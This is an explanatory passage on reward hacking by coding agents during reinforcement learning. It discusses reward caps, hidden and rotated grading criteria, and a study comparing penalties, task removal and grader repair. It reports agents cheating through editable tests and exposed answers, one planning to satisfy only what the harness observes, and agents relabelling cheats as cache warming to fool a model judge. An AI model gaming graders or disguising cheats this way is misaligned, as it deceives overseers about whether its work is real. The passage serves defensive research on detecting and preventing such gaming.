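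A cap limits how much an agent can gain from the proxy. With a cap of 0.15, the split and the consolidation both earn 0.15, so training would reinforce either of them over the unchanged code but neither over the other. A cap also protects against the normalization effect, because once every attempt in a group reaches the cap, the rewards are equal and GRPO has no differences to amplify. This is consistent with Wang's analysis, in which a reward stops influencing training when attempts no longer differ on it. Rounding scores to coarse steps would also remove meaningless differences, such as 0.600 against 0.601. The drawback of a cap is that an agent would earn nothing extra for a refactoring good enough to exceed it.

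Hiding the grading criteria protects less in training than in an exam. The agents that Ma and colleagues studied never saw the test code, and one still planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". In reinforcement learning, an agent doesn't need the names of the criteria, because it can find out which edits raise the reward by trying them thousands of times. Rotating the criteria has a similar limit. If a grader picks 5 of 20 criteria at random for each attempt and rewards the share that the patch meets, the expected reward is the same as if it used all 20. Rotation saves grading time, but the agent still learns to satisfy the whole list. To catch something new, the builder has to add criteria that weren't on the list, or reserve some for evaluation.

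The arithmetic shows how these three remedies would affect the rewards for a given set of patches, but only an experiment on repositories could show how an agent would adapt to them.

### What to do when the agent finds a trick

Once someone finds a trick, the builder can punish it, remove the affected tasks or repair the grader. *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (Lu, Mao and colleagues, 2026) compares these responses in 20 GRPO runs with a 4-billion-parameter model. The main runs used 256 small Python repositories with deliberate weaknesses, such as editable tests or exposed answers. The researchers had first trained the model on 3,000 examples of cheating and 8,000 honest ones, so it began with some knowledge of how to cheat. The table shows results on 120 separate tasks with weaknesses still in place.

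| Response during training | Tasks solved honestly in at least one of eight attempts | Attempts that cheated |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 21.7% | 83.0% |
| Penalize outputs that a model judge finds suspicious | 24.2% | 86.9% |
| Penalize attempts that fail checks run on the code | 38.3% | 0.0% |
| Remove tasks with a suspicious attempt | 21.7% | 89.4% |
| Ignore suspicious attempts | 40.0% | 0.1% |
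| Repair the weakness | 46.7% | 0.0% |

When the model judge penalized cheating, the agent learned to describe its cheating as something innocent, such as warming up a cache. The checks that ran the code were harder to evade, but they also gave a reward of zero to honest solutions that were too slow and penalized more than ten times as many valid solutions as real cheats. Removing every task that triggered an alarm eliminated 251 of the 256 tasks by step 55, because a single false alarm among 16 attempts was enough.

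Repair did best partly because Lu and colleagues could test it. They accepted a change to a grader only if it blocked the known cheat and still accepted a solution known to be valid. Quality proxies have no equally firm standard, but a builder could follow a similar procedure, using a collection of refactorings that maintainers had accepted and tricks that reviewers had caught. If the arbitrary split turns up in training, a revised proxy should score it below the consolidation without lowering the scores of the accepted refactorings. The collection would reflect the reviewers' disagreements, and new tricks might not resemble the ones in it.

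People can find these tricks by reading samples of rewarded patches. If 5% of the patches use the same trick, a random sample of 50 has a 92% chance of including at least one of them. If only 1% use it, the chance is 39%. Reading the patches with the highest rewards first should improve those odds, because a successful trick tends to raise the score. Reviewers are more likely to agree that `part_1` is a bad name than that a shared function belongs in another file, so spot checks are better for catching blatant gaming than for judging subtle design choices.

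A team can use an independent measure to decide when to stop training. Masud and colleagues suggest that researchers report how well a proxy's rankings match a trusted measure, how sensitive the results are to the weights, and whether reward and accuracy diverge during training. For refactoring, the independent measure could be a judge from another company, maintainers' ratings or success on later changes. The team might check it on a fixed set of tasks every 20 training steps and halt if the proxy has risen at three checks in a row while the independent measure has fallen. The threshold would have to allow for noise, since a small set of tasks can produce several bad results in a row by chance.

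Lu and colleagues have evidence that stopping training early is worth some false alarms. In one run, they began repairing the training tasks after the model had already learned to cheat. Cheating on those tasks fell from 88.3% of attempts to none within two steps. On the separate tasks, which still had weaknesses, the model cheated in 85.7% of attempts even after 80 steps of this training. Returning to a copy of the model saved before the cheating began may therefore work better than trying to train the cheating away.

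The independent measure also becomes less reliable as a team uses it to make decisions. If the team restarts training with new settings until the measure looks good, it is selecting models by that measure, much as best-of-$n$ selects programs by a score. It would then need another measure, not used in any of those decisions, to find out whether the code had improved.
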